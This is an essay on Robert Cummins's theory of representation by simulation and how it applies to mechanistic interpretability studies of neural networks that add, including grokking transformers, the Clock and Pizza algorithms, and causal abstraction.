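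Intentions are even less useful for explaining mental representation. Cummins argues in an earlier chapter of the book, *Mental Representation and Meaning*, that people use words and road signs intending to communicate something, but don't use their own mental representations that way and are usually unaware of them. A theory based on intended use would therefore require parts of the mind to have intentions and beliefs of their own, and there is no reason to believe that they do.

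### Representation as a by-product of simulation

Cummins calls this kind of representation *s-representation*, where the "s" stands for "simulation". One function simulates another when it matches that function, more or less closely, under an interpretation. An element of the simulating function s-represents whatever the interpretation assigns to it. In this sense, a parabola represents the path of a projectile, and a linear equation represents a set of data. Cummins thinks scientists already know how s-representation works, because they have long used mathematical models.

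For example, nobody thinks that a linear equation represents how far a falling body has travelled at each moment just because someone meant it to. Similarly, suppose a programmer writing a program to play bridge says, "This data structure represents the opponent's hand." If the program fails completely, the data structure doesn't represent the hand, even if it contains the symbol "K-clubs" and everyone reads this as the king of clubs. Strictly speaking, the programmer should say that it was *meant* to represent the hand.

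The programmer might be able to fix this without changing the data structure, because the mistake may be in the procedures that use it. So what a symbol s-represents depends on the processes that operate on it, and we can't settle what it represents before asking what the system does with it. A failure may also be hard to locate. A poor model can have one wrong number in it, but often we can say only that the whole model doesn't fit very well.

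Simulation comes in degrees, so s-representation does too. Cummins says that Galileo's geometry couldn't simulate mechanics perfectly, but came much closer than its competitors. Whether we say that Galileo misrepresented mechanical reality or failed to represent it depends only on how bad the failure is. The purpose of a model often matters too. A linear model of a society might be good enough for some purposes and not for others, and people might prefer it to a more accurate model because its mathematics is easier.

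S-representation is also relative to the function simulated. Suppose the three-state device wears out, so that pressing $c$ twice now turns on $c$ instead of $b$. The device still simulates addition modulo 3, with one mistake, but it also perfectly simulates a function that is just like addition modulo 3 except that $2 + 2 = 2$. Cummins says the light for $c$ is both a wrong answer to the first problem and a right answer to the second. To explain how the device adds modulo 3 as well as it does, we need the first description, and the truth of the second doesn't make it any worse.

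This is how Cummins avoids the disjunction problem, which arises for covariance theories. If a state occurs in response to cats and also, in bad light, to small dogs, such a theory seems to imply that the state represents "cat or small dog" and is never wrong. Cummins accepts that we can always reinterpret a misrepresentation of one thing as an accurate representation of something else, but says this does no harm to the explanation. That seems right if we already know what we want to explain, but is less satisfying if we want to know whether the device has made a mistake. S-representation would let us describe the line-breaking model's response to "@@" either as a miscount or as a correct count from a different starting point. In 1996 Cummins gave a different account of error.

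This theory also requires little for a state to have content. Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, gives a version of Cummins's adder and remarks that "mappings are cheap". She says many philosophers therefore want a more robust relation between a state and what it represents, such as a causal connection or an evolutionary function. Cummins accepts that a system usually has more than one interpretation, but he rejects some mappings because the system, not the mapping, has to do the computing. He admits that he can't define this requirement.

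### The difference from conceptual-role semantics

Cummins reached his theory partly by elimination. In the first chapter of the book, he listed four accounts of what representation is, based on similarity, covariance, evolutionary history and functional role. He asked which of them fits the computational theory of cognition, the view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols according to rules. Similarity doesn't fit, because data structures do not resemble what they represent. In his view, covariance doesn't fit either, because computational theories use representation to explain how a system's states come to vary with the world, so they can't define representation as that variation. He rejected evolutionary history partly because, on the computational theory, what a system can think depends on its present structure and not on its past.

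The remaining option is functional role, and the best-known theory based on it is conceptual-role semantics, according to which a mental state has its content because of the part it plays in inference and other cognitive processes. Block (1986), who defends the theory, calls it a variant of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in the mind. For instance, a state would be a thought about cats if it tended to result from the thoughts that normally lead people to think about cats, and to lead to the thought that an animal is present.

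Cummins thinks his theory and conceptual-role semantics are ontologically equivalent, meaning that the same facts about a system give its states the same contents. Suppose the causal relations among a machine's states match the inferential relations among someone's thoughts, and one state corresponds to the thought about cats. According to conceptual-role semantics, that state represents cats. Because the relations match, the machine also simulates the pattern of thought under an interpretation that assigns cats to that state, so the state s-represents cats too. Conversely, if the machine simulates the pattern, its states must stand in the relations that conceptual-role semantics requires.

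Unlike interpretational semantics, conceptual-role semantics ties representation to thinking, so it doesn't apply to calculators. Cummins regards this as perverse. The computational theory of cognition aims to explain thinking in terms of representation and computation, which we already understand fairly well from machines that don't think. That explanation loses most of its interest if representation exists only where there is thinking.

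The two theories also differ in what they explain. Students often complain that conceptual-role semantics is circular, because it defines representation in terms of cognitive processes. The standard reply is that we can define all the processes and states together, by their causal relations to one another and to inputs and outputs. Cummins agrees that this makes the definition non-circular, but thinks the students have noticed a real problem. The theory specifies which place in a network of causes a state must have to be a thought about cats, but doesn't explain why having that place should amount to meaning anything. Cummins's own answer is that the state's role in the simulation is to track cats.

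This also gives Cummins a reply to Stephen Stich, who asks why a theory of how a computer works should mention meaning at all, since the computer responds to a symbol's physical form and not to its meaning. Cummins replies that an interpretation connects the physical process with the capacity we wanted to explain. Without it, we could still predict which light on an adding machine will come on, but we could not explain how the machine adds. Cummins thinks Stich's question would have no good answer if the purpose of meaning were to help cause behaviour.

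A few years later Cummins had become more critical of the rival theory. In *Conceptual role semantics and the explanatory role of content* (1992), he argued that there is more to representational content than conceptual-role semantics can account for.

### Representing something is not believing it

Cummins offers s-representation as an account of representation in computational systems, not of belief. Calculators represent numbers but have no beliefs or desires. Many philosophers suppose that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the right place, which they call a "belief box". Cummins describes this as a powerful empirical theory that might be false. A system could get to his house by following directions such as "go left after three intersections". It would know, in a sense, where he lives, but like the word processor's search routine, it would have no representation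 of what it knows.

*Representation in classical computational theories*, a chapter of the book *Representation Reconsidered*, supports distinguishing the two. Some philosophers say that the symbols in a computational theory of mind are representations because beliefs turn out to be those symbols. The chapter objects that this is circular, because we have to show that the symbols act as representations before we can propose that they are beliefs. It also argues that a theory might explain how we turn representations of a chessboard into representations of moves without supposing that any intermediate state represents anything.

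In its simplest form, the Tower Bridge picture interprets only the buttons and the display, not the positions of the wheel in the three-state device. Cummins would extend the interpretation to those positions by counting the data structures a program builds along the way as outputs too. Each step then has its own small bridge, and the interpretation has to fit every step as well as the whole computation.

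Cummins also developed his account with ordinary computer programs in mind, which operate on the same symbols that we interpret. He notes that neural networks using what he calls truly distributed representation are different, because their computation consists of operations on individual units, while we interpret patterns across many units.

### The specification problem

This kind of explanation also requires a function that we can specify independently of the system. We can say what addition is without mentioning any machine, and then ask how a given machine instantiates it. To explain thinking in the same way, we first need to say what function a thinker instantiates. Cummins calls this the specification problem, and says that it increasingly looks like the hardest part of the computational approach.

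On the computational theory, a system thinks about a subject by moving from propositions about it to others that follow from them, much as scientists do. If we built a machine to carry out Galileo's geometry, its steps would stand for inferences about moving bodies. This works because mechanics has laws, but there are no special laws of clothing. Clothes obey the laws of physics and economics, and there are rules about what to wear to a wedding and what needs ironing. Cummins doubts that anyone could turn such rules into a program that captures what people know about clothes. He suspects the same is true of remembering faces and finding one's way home. Experts on such subjects may rely on examples rather than rules, as Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued.

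The lack of special laws doesn't seem to imply that there is no function. We could specify a function from photographs to names by listing the right name for each photograph, even though there is no science of faces. But we couldn't learn from such a list what makes the names right, or what to expect from a new photograph.

For some parts of the mind we can do much better than a list. Egan discusses a theory by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise of how people reach for things. One step subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the object to get the displacement the hand needs. A sailor could use the same subtraction to set a course for buried treasure, given the distance and bearing of both ship and treasure from the home port. We can state this function precisely without mentioning brains, but because it is the same in both cases, it doesn't distinguish reaching from navigation.

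If the problem has no general solution, Cummins thinks we will have to define cognition by pointing to human beings and saying that it is whatever they do when they solve problems or find their way home. A system would then count as cognitive if we couldn't tell it apart from a human in the relevant respects, which is how Alan Turing approached the question in 1950. This would weaken Cummins's case against conceptual-role semantics, which he criticized for starting with a human being, whom we already know to think, and assuming that whatever structure is found there is the right one. His own theory does better only where we can say in advance what the system is supposed to be computing.

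Training a neural network avoids only part of this difficulty. In his 2000 essay, Cummins argues that deciding how to describe the inputs and the correct responses is no easier for people who train networks than for programmers. This is easy for the line-breaking task, because we can say where a line should break without looking inside the model.

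## A trained network that adds, analysed as Cummins analyses an adding machine

The device with three buttons and three lights adds modulo 3 because somebody built its wheel to turn the right number of places. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a small transformer that adds modulo 113 by a method nobody built into it. Other researchers have since studied the case many times and have disputed one part of the original account.

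The network receives two numbers and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Its answer is the one with the highest score. Each number arrives as a separate symbol, like a button on the device, and nothing in the code for 50 makes it more like 51 than like 7. Four attention heads and a layer of 512 neurons lie between input and output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it, or outputs zero if the sum is negative. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the rest right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Memorising the training pairs couldn't have produced this, so the network must have learned a general method.

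### Adding by rotation

The method resembles the wheel in the three-state device. Suppose a wheel has 113 places and each number $a$ turns it $14a$ places. Then 50 turns it 700 places, or six full turns and 22 places, and 80 turns it 1,120 places, or nine full turns and 103 places. Together they bring the wheel to place 125, which is the same as place 12. The right answer is 17, because $50+80=130$ and $130-113=17$. Turning the wheel for 17 alone moves it 238 places, or two full turns and 12 places, so it also ends at place 12.

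The network does this with sines and cosines. Let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so that the wheel just described has $k=14$. The network first turns each number $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of its place on the wheel. Write $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the two angles, $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, so that $\alpha+\beta$ is $w_k(a+b)$. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network then combines the two numbers by the identities

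$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

For $k=14$, 50 has cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940, and 80 has cosine 0.849 and sine −0.528. The first identity gives $0.341 \times 0.849 + 0.940 \times 0.528 = 0.786$, which is the cosine for place 12.

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer $c$ a score based on

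$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

The values of $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed for each candidate, so a weighted sum is enough to compute its score. The score is largest, at 1, when $c=17$. But 9 and 25 are next to 17 on this wheel, at places 13 and 11, and their cosines are 0.998. The network therefore uses five wheels, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the scores. If all five had equal weight, 17 would get a total of 5, while 9 and 25 would get about 1.4 each.

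In the Tower Bridge picture, the upper span is addition modulo 113, and the lower span runs from pairs of input symbols to the output with the highest score. The interpretation assigns to each symbol the number it coded in the training data. Other interpretations also work. If we double every number, the symbols for 50, 80 and 17 stand for 100, 47 and 34, and $100+47$ is still 34 modulo 113. The wheels are the program between the two ends, and they have their own interpretation, in which certain patterns of neuron activity stand for the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$. Each step therefore has a small bridge of the kind Cummins wanted.

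A functional analysis is supposed to appeal to capacities that are simpler for the system being analysed. Trigonometry can meet this standard in explaining how a network adds, because a network consists largely of weighted sums, and the first and last steps need nothing else. The middle step needs multiplication, which is harder for a network, and this is the step that later researchers have disputed.

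### How well the analysis fits

At the input end, Nanda and colleagues broke the vectors for the 113 numbers down into waves. Only six frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them. At the output end, the matrix that turns neuron activity into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size.

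The evidence about the middle of the computation comes from the neuron activity along these ten directions. For the cosine at $k=14$, the activity was roughly 44.6 times the product of the two cosines minus 43.6 times the product of the two sines. The two multipliers are nearly equal, and the identity requires them to be equal. Across the ten directions, the predicted sine or cosine of $w_k(a+b)$ explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation in activity. A sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variation in the final scores.

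A good fit could still be a coincidence that plays no part in the computation, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the network and measured the effect on the loss, which is low when the network gives right answers a high probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Keeping only the ten directions of neuron activity halved the loss, while removing those ten raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability.

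So the network does better when it follows the analysis more closely. In Cummins's terms, it simulates the procedure imperfectly, and the ablations remove some of the imperfections. The ablations give stronger evidence than a probe could, because they show that the network depends on these states and hardly at all on anything else in the same places.

The training history also illustrates the difference between computing the same function and executing the same program. Systems compute the same function if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, but they execute the same program only if they reach those outputs by the same steps. After about 1,400 passes the network had memorised its training pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes the wheels gradually took shape, although its results on those pairs hardly changed, and by about 14,000 passes the memorised answers had largely gone. On the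 training pairs, the network computed the same function throughout this period, but it went from working like the device with a separate wire for each pair of buttons to working like the device with the wheel.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Fully trained networks may also differ in this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and gave the name "the Clock" to the procedure Nanda and colleagues described. They also trained a variant whose attention heads could not respond to the input, and concluded that it used a different procedure, which they called the Pizza.

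Both procedures begin by placing the numbers on circles. The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplication. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The part in the large brackets depends only on $a+b$, so all pairs with the same sum modulo 59 have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network only has to determine which line. It can do this with absolute values, which its neurons compute easily.

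This procedure has a weakness. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The final scores reflect this weakness:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

A Pizza network should therefore give the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The variant got 32.8 per cent of the sums right with only one of its circles and 91.4 per cent with three.

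In the variant, the score for the right answer did depend strongly on $a-b$. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula explained only 75 per cent. Both networks give the right sum, but their winning scores vary in different ways, which is the same sort of evidence as the delays that distinguish Cummins's two multiplying machines.

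Zhong and colleagues could make the Clock or the Pizza more likely by adjusting how far attention could respond to the input, and some networks seemed to mix the two. Many networks did neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly placed the numbers on circles, and the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent for transformers with two to four layers. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have come close. But some clearly arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

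### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. So one can add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number below 91 that fits both results.

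Because 113 is prime, this doesn't work exactly, but something similar does. On the wheel with $k=14$, the nearest neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25. On the wheel with $k=35$, they are 59 and 88. Each wheel narrows the answer down to a group of neighbours, and 17 is the only number in both groups. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if a network's neurons follow waves of this kind, the number of frequencies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number they found in trained networks grew in about the same way.

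An abstract algorithm, in their sense, is a template that leaves some details open. For example, programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures and get different machine code. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza could still differ in how they carry out the steps.

Some of the same researchers later examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of the Clock and the Pizza (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025). In both, the total input to the neurons for a given frequency lay almost entirely on a flat disc, with two dimensions capturing more than 99 per cent of the variation. Adding the two points on the circle, as the Pizza does, gives such a disc. Across 703 trained models, the two designs were nearly indistinguishable in which pairs of numbers made each neuron most active.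 Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible but does not arise naturally.

If they are right, the network adds the points before the neurons act, instead of multiplying cosines, and the neurons produce the sines and cosines of the sum by cutting off negative values. This would correct the middle of the original analysis but leave its beginning, its end and the ablations intact. The two designs would still differ, because Zhong and colleagues found that the final scores depended on $a-b$ much more in one network than in the other.

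Whether the two networks execute the same program depends on how detailed the program's flow chart is. For Cummins, a system executes a program if the program's flow chart describes the system's causal structure. A rough chart with the steps "place the numbers on circles, combine them, and add up the scores" fits both networks, but a more detailed chart that requires attention to multiply cosines may fit neither. The question still isn't arbitrary, because a network that had memorised its answers would not fit even the rough chart.

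Sometimes researchers need a better interpretation before they can find any program. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Earlier analyses of such networks used waves suited to addition, and found every frequency in use and no clear procedure. The paper renumbers the inputs by their logarithms. Modulo 113, for instance, $3^4=81$ and $3^8=7$, so one can multiply 81 by 7 by adding their logarithms, 4 and 8, to get $3^{12}=2$. Under this numbering only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding. The earlier researchers were in much the same position as Cummins's archaeologist, who has not yet found an interpretation.

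### Addition in language models

A language model has to add while also doing everything else it has learned, so its method is harder to isolate. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths. The first estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The second finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95.

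The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that isn't obviously about arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, which has the last digit expected from 9 + 9.

When asked how it got 95, the model generated the explanation that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is a correct analysis of addition, but apparently not of how this model adds. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them. Cummins warned that an analysis may describe only one way to do a task, which seems to be true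 of the school method of carrying.

The two-path account is less secure than the account of the small network. Lindsey and colleagues traced the paths in a replacement model, which uses easily interpreted features in place of the original neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*, warn that the replacement may use different mechanisms from the original. Their largest replacement for a smaller model predicted the same next token as that model on only half of the test prompts. For any single prompt, they add corrections that make the outputs match, but the mechanisms may still differ, so they also test the original model by intervention. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

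Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in three medium-sized language models. They found that the models encode numbers along a generalised helix, a curve that circles as it advances. In the model they describe in most detail, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$, and later layers use it to produce the answer. At some layers, this helix described the activations better with 9 parameters than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

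Kantamneni and Tegmark also used interventions to show that the helix matters for addition. But they infer that all three models use the Clock on the grounds that computing the helix for $a+b$ is the central step of that procedure. This doesn't follow, because the Pizza also produces the sine and cosine of the sum. Finding them shows what the model has computed at that point but not how it computed them.

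*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does not move six places round a circle, although language models encode the months in one. It uses waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than a period of 12. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

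Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving the relevant part of the model's activations from a question about months to an ordinary addition problem. The model then gave the predicted sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, and it never gave a month. The test also shows that the state in layer 18 represents the sum before the model converts it to a month, rather than a position in the year. If it represented a position in the year, sums of 3 and 15 would have had the same effect, because both lead to March, but they led to different numbers.

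It is less clear how much these waves contribute to the model's answer. To change the answer by adjusting the waves alone, Feucht and colleagues had to make them ten times their natural size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the work from Goodfire, where several of them are based, calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete". The explanation may also fit the two paths in Claude. A wave of period 10 tracks the last digit and a long one tracks rough size, so the two studies could be describing similar methods in different terms. But they used different models and tools, and neither shows that the methods are the same.

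*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the 28 neurons implement a general and reliable algorithm, so we can expect the model to handle new cases of addition as long as these neurons control its output. Often they don't. The model gets only 82 per cent of questions about months right even when the interval is a year or less, and most of its mistakes occur when the answer passes the end of the year. Feucht and colleagues took activations from questions that the model answers wrongly, such as which month is twenty months after October, and moved them into an addition problem. The model then produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63 per cent of the time. In those cases it had added correctly on the original question but failed to turn the sum into the right month.

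## Whether mechanistic interpretability is functional analysis

Feucht and colleagues could tell where Llama-3.1-8B went wrong on questions about months because they had split the task into two steps, adding and then converting the sum to a month. Splitting a task this way looks like functional analysis in Cummins's sense. But philosophers who write about interpretability usually describe its explanations as mechanistic, and some philosophers of psychology think a functional analysis is just an unfinished mechanistic explanation.

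### From a capacity to its parts

A functional analysis of a network has to divide one of its capacities into simpler ones and, where these belong to parts of the network, identify which part has each one. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook find both steps in the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some of its neurons respond to curves. To find out how, Olah's team followed the connections from these neurons back towards the input. Near the input they found neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. Later neurons combine these responses to detect rough lines, then lines and simple curves, and finally curves.

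Kästner and Crook call dividing a capacity into simpler ones "decomposition" and assigning these to parts "localization". They take both terms from the philosophy of biology, along with "recomposition", which means rebuilding the system from what one has learned. Olah's team did this too when one member built a curve detector with the same structure as the original and set its weights by hand. It responded to test images much as the original did, which is good evidence that the team's description left out little of importance.

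InceptionV1's designers specified its layers but not its curve circuit, which formed across five of those layers during training. To decide which neurons belong to the circuit, we can adapt a test that Cummins gave for the nervous system in a footnote to his 1975 paper. Something belongs to the nervous system, he wrote, if its capacities figure in an analysis of how the organism responds to stimuli and coordinates its movements. Glial cells are certainly part of the brain, but he thought it an open question whether they were part of the nervous system or merely auxiliary to it. Similarly, a neuron is in a layer because of the network's design, but it is in a circuit only if it helps explain what the circuit can do.

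The behavior to be explained can also be a mistake. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook point out that highlighting the label as the important part of the image does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers explained the mistake by finding neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

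### How much a circuit explains

Cummins measured the explanatory interest of an analysis by how much simpler the analysing capacities are than the original, how different they are from it in type, and how complex their organisation is. The curve circuit does moderately well on these measures. Detecting an edge is simpler than detecting a curve, but it is the same type of thing. The organisation involves about 50,000 parameters, although Olah's team could describe the algorithm in a few sentences. The analysis becomes more interesting if we take it one stage further, because the edge detectors only compute weighted sums of pixel values, which is not much like seeing.

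The line-breaking circuit does better, because comparing two counts is quite different from predicting a word, and several attention heads have to work together to do it. At the other extreme, suppose someone explains a model's capacity to write French by a feature that makes French words more likely. This may be true, and useful to anyone who wants to stop the model writing French, but it resembles explaining the circulatory system's noise by the noises of its parts. The capacity we wanted to explain reappears in a component, and there is hardly any organisation to describe.

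A circuit can score well on these measures and still be a false account of the network. Interpretability researchers can check whether a network goes through the proposed steps, but Cummins did not provide a way to do this.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. Their example is a kind of task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. An obvious algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results.

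Their answer relies on causal abstraction, a relation between a network $\mathcal{L}$ and an algorithm $\mathcal{H}$. Both consist of variables, with rules that determine some variables from others. An intervention overrides one or more of these rules, for example by holding a variable at a fixed value. Let $\mathrm{Run}$ give the values of all the variables once the system has run. We need an alignment map $\tau$, which takes states of the network to values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map $\omega$, which takes interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention $i$ in the chosen set, it must be true that

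$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and interpret the result. On the right, we make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm and run that. A diagram commutes when two such routes always end in the same place. This is the Tower Bridge picture again, except that we can now intervene partway along either span.

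An interchange intervention is the usual way to test this. Suppose we think a certain state of the network represents whether the shapes match.

1. Run the network on an input with matching shapes and different faces. The output should be "no".
2. Run it on an input with different shapes, and record the state in question.
3. Run the first input again, but put in the recorded state.

The algorithm now has "shapes differ" and "faces differ", so it predicts "yes". If the network outputs "yes", it has passed the test for this pair of inputs. When each shape and each face can take only two values, there are 16 inputs and 256 ordered pairs, so researchers could try every pair. With a language model, they can try only a sample. Feucht and colleagues did something similar when they moved activations from a question about months into an addition problem.

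Cummins's condition for instantiating a function is close to a special case. If the only interventions are choices of input, and we interpret only the output, then the equation requires just that the network's outputs correspond to the algorithm's. One difference is that Cummins's mapping is one-to-one, while an alignment map may ignore distinctions. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two units compute

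$$\max(0,\,x_1-x_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\,x_2-x_1),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ code the two shapes. If the shapes match, both units are at zero. If they differ, one unit or the other is at 1, and the alignment map treats these two states as the same.

The more important difference concerns the steps in between. Cummins required only that the program's flow chart, with its arrows read as causes, fit the system. Another example from Geiger and colleagues shows why the fit needs testing. In a hypothetical device, one component registers whether the shapes match, but nothing uses this component. A different component works out the answer directly from all four inputs. The device gets every answer right, and a probe would find "shapes match" in the unused component. But if we swap that component's state, the output stays the same, when according to the algorithm it should change. The component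 can register a match, but this does not help explain how the device does the task, so by Cummins's 1975 definition it is not the component's function.

Interchange interventions therefore give a fairly exact meaning to "arrows read as causes", but the result depends on which alignment maps we allow. Even the device with the idle component satisfies the equation if we redescribe its states in an elaborate enough way.

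### Mechanisms and sketches

Williams and colleagues, like Kästner and Crook, think that interpretability researchers are looking for mechanistic explanations. These are supposed to include details that a functional analysis can leave out. A functional analysis may say only that something stores the faces a person has seen, while a mechanistic explanation must also describe what stores them, for example by naming a brain region.

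Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation differ only in completeness, and that a functional analysis is a "mechanism sketch", a mechanistic explanation with gaps. *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a short announcement of their paper, says that adding the missing facts about structure turns a functional analysis into a full mechanistic explanation. One of their reasons is that a simpler capacity has to belong to specific components, or to a specific arrangement of them. Otherwise it might be an arbitrary part of the larger capacity and explain nothing.

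This argument works best for analyses that already divide the system into boxes. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* is sympathetic to Piccinini and Craver but exempts analyses that divide a task into smaller tasks for the whole system, as a recipe does. Even if some components must be responsible for each smaller task, an analysis that ascribes the tasks to the whole system does not describe those components, and it has to meet different standards. The paper also objects that Piccinini and Craver infer what psychologists' theories are from how psychologists *ought* to support them. It suggests checking the historical record instead to see whether psychologists have replaced functional terms with names of neural structures.

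Interpretability researchers would look like mechanists under such a test. After Nanda and colleagues worked out that their network adds by rotation, others asked exactly how its neurons combine the two numbers, rather than settling for the claim that something in the network does, and treated the answer as a correction to the original account.

Defenders of functional analysis reply that structural detail is sometimes irrelevant. In an experiment by Saul Sternberg, which Lawrence Shapiro uses against Piccinini and Craver, people memorised a list of numbers, saw a test number, and pulled a lever to indicate whether it had been on the list. They took equally long whether or not it had been. If they had stopped searching at the first match, they would have answered faster when the number was on the list. Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list every time. This explains the equal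 times, and naming a brain region doesn't seem to add anything to the explanation. Shapiro again defends functional analysis as a distinct kind of explanation in a later paper, *A tale of two explanatory styles in cognitive psychology* (2019).

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, accepts Shapiro's point for questions about why one thing happened rather than another, but not for questions about everything that made a difference to a particular response. For the second kind of question, Rumana thinks Piccinini and Craver are right that leaving out the parts doesn't create a new kind of explanation. Bringing in the task might, however. Sternberg's instructions made some responses correct and others incorrect, and a functional analysis explains how people manage to give the correct ones. It matches steps in the task to steps in the person: the person represents the numbers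 that the marks on the paper stand for, and identifies whether the test number is on the list. If what counts as correct doesn't depend on the mechanism, a functional analysis involves something that no description of the mechanism contains. Rumana leaves open whether tasks are independent in this way.

Other replies are weaker for neural networks than for people. *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020) points out that psychologists and neuroscientists use different basic concepts and test their models by different methods. In interpretability, the same researchers usually study both the behaviour and the parts, often in the same experiment. De Vivo (2016), in *Reconciling New Mechanism and Psychological Explanation*, argues that psychology can have explanations of its own even if they are not different in kind from those of neuroscience, because the two disciplines answer different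 questions. This argument does seem to apply to neural networks. Someone who asks why a model broke a line at 42 characters may want to hear that the next word wouldn't fit, rather than which attention heads were involved.

Cummins also joined this dispute, in a 2017 chapter with Roth that *The Distinctness Question* lists among the criticisms of Piccinini and Craver. *David M. Kaplan, Explanation and Integration in Mind and Brain Science*, Dewhurst's 2018 review of the book that contains the chapter, places the chapter among approaches that would connect the two sciences without reducing one to the other.

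It is also not entirely clear what "structure" means in a network. De Vivo notes that the length of an arrow in a psychologist's diagram of working memory doesn't represent distance in the brain, whereas diagrams of mechanisms are often drawn to scale. Diagrams of circuits in a network are like the psychologist's, because an artificial neuron is a step in a calculation, and its size and location on a chip don't matter to the explanation. Even the most detailed account of a circuit is therefore abstract compared with an account of the chip. Williams and colleagues would not see this as a problem, since they think mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms and no single level is the truly mechanistic one. A neuron's firing is an activity at one level, and the opening and closing of ion channels explains it at a lower level.

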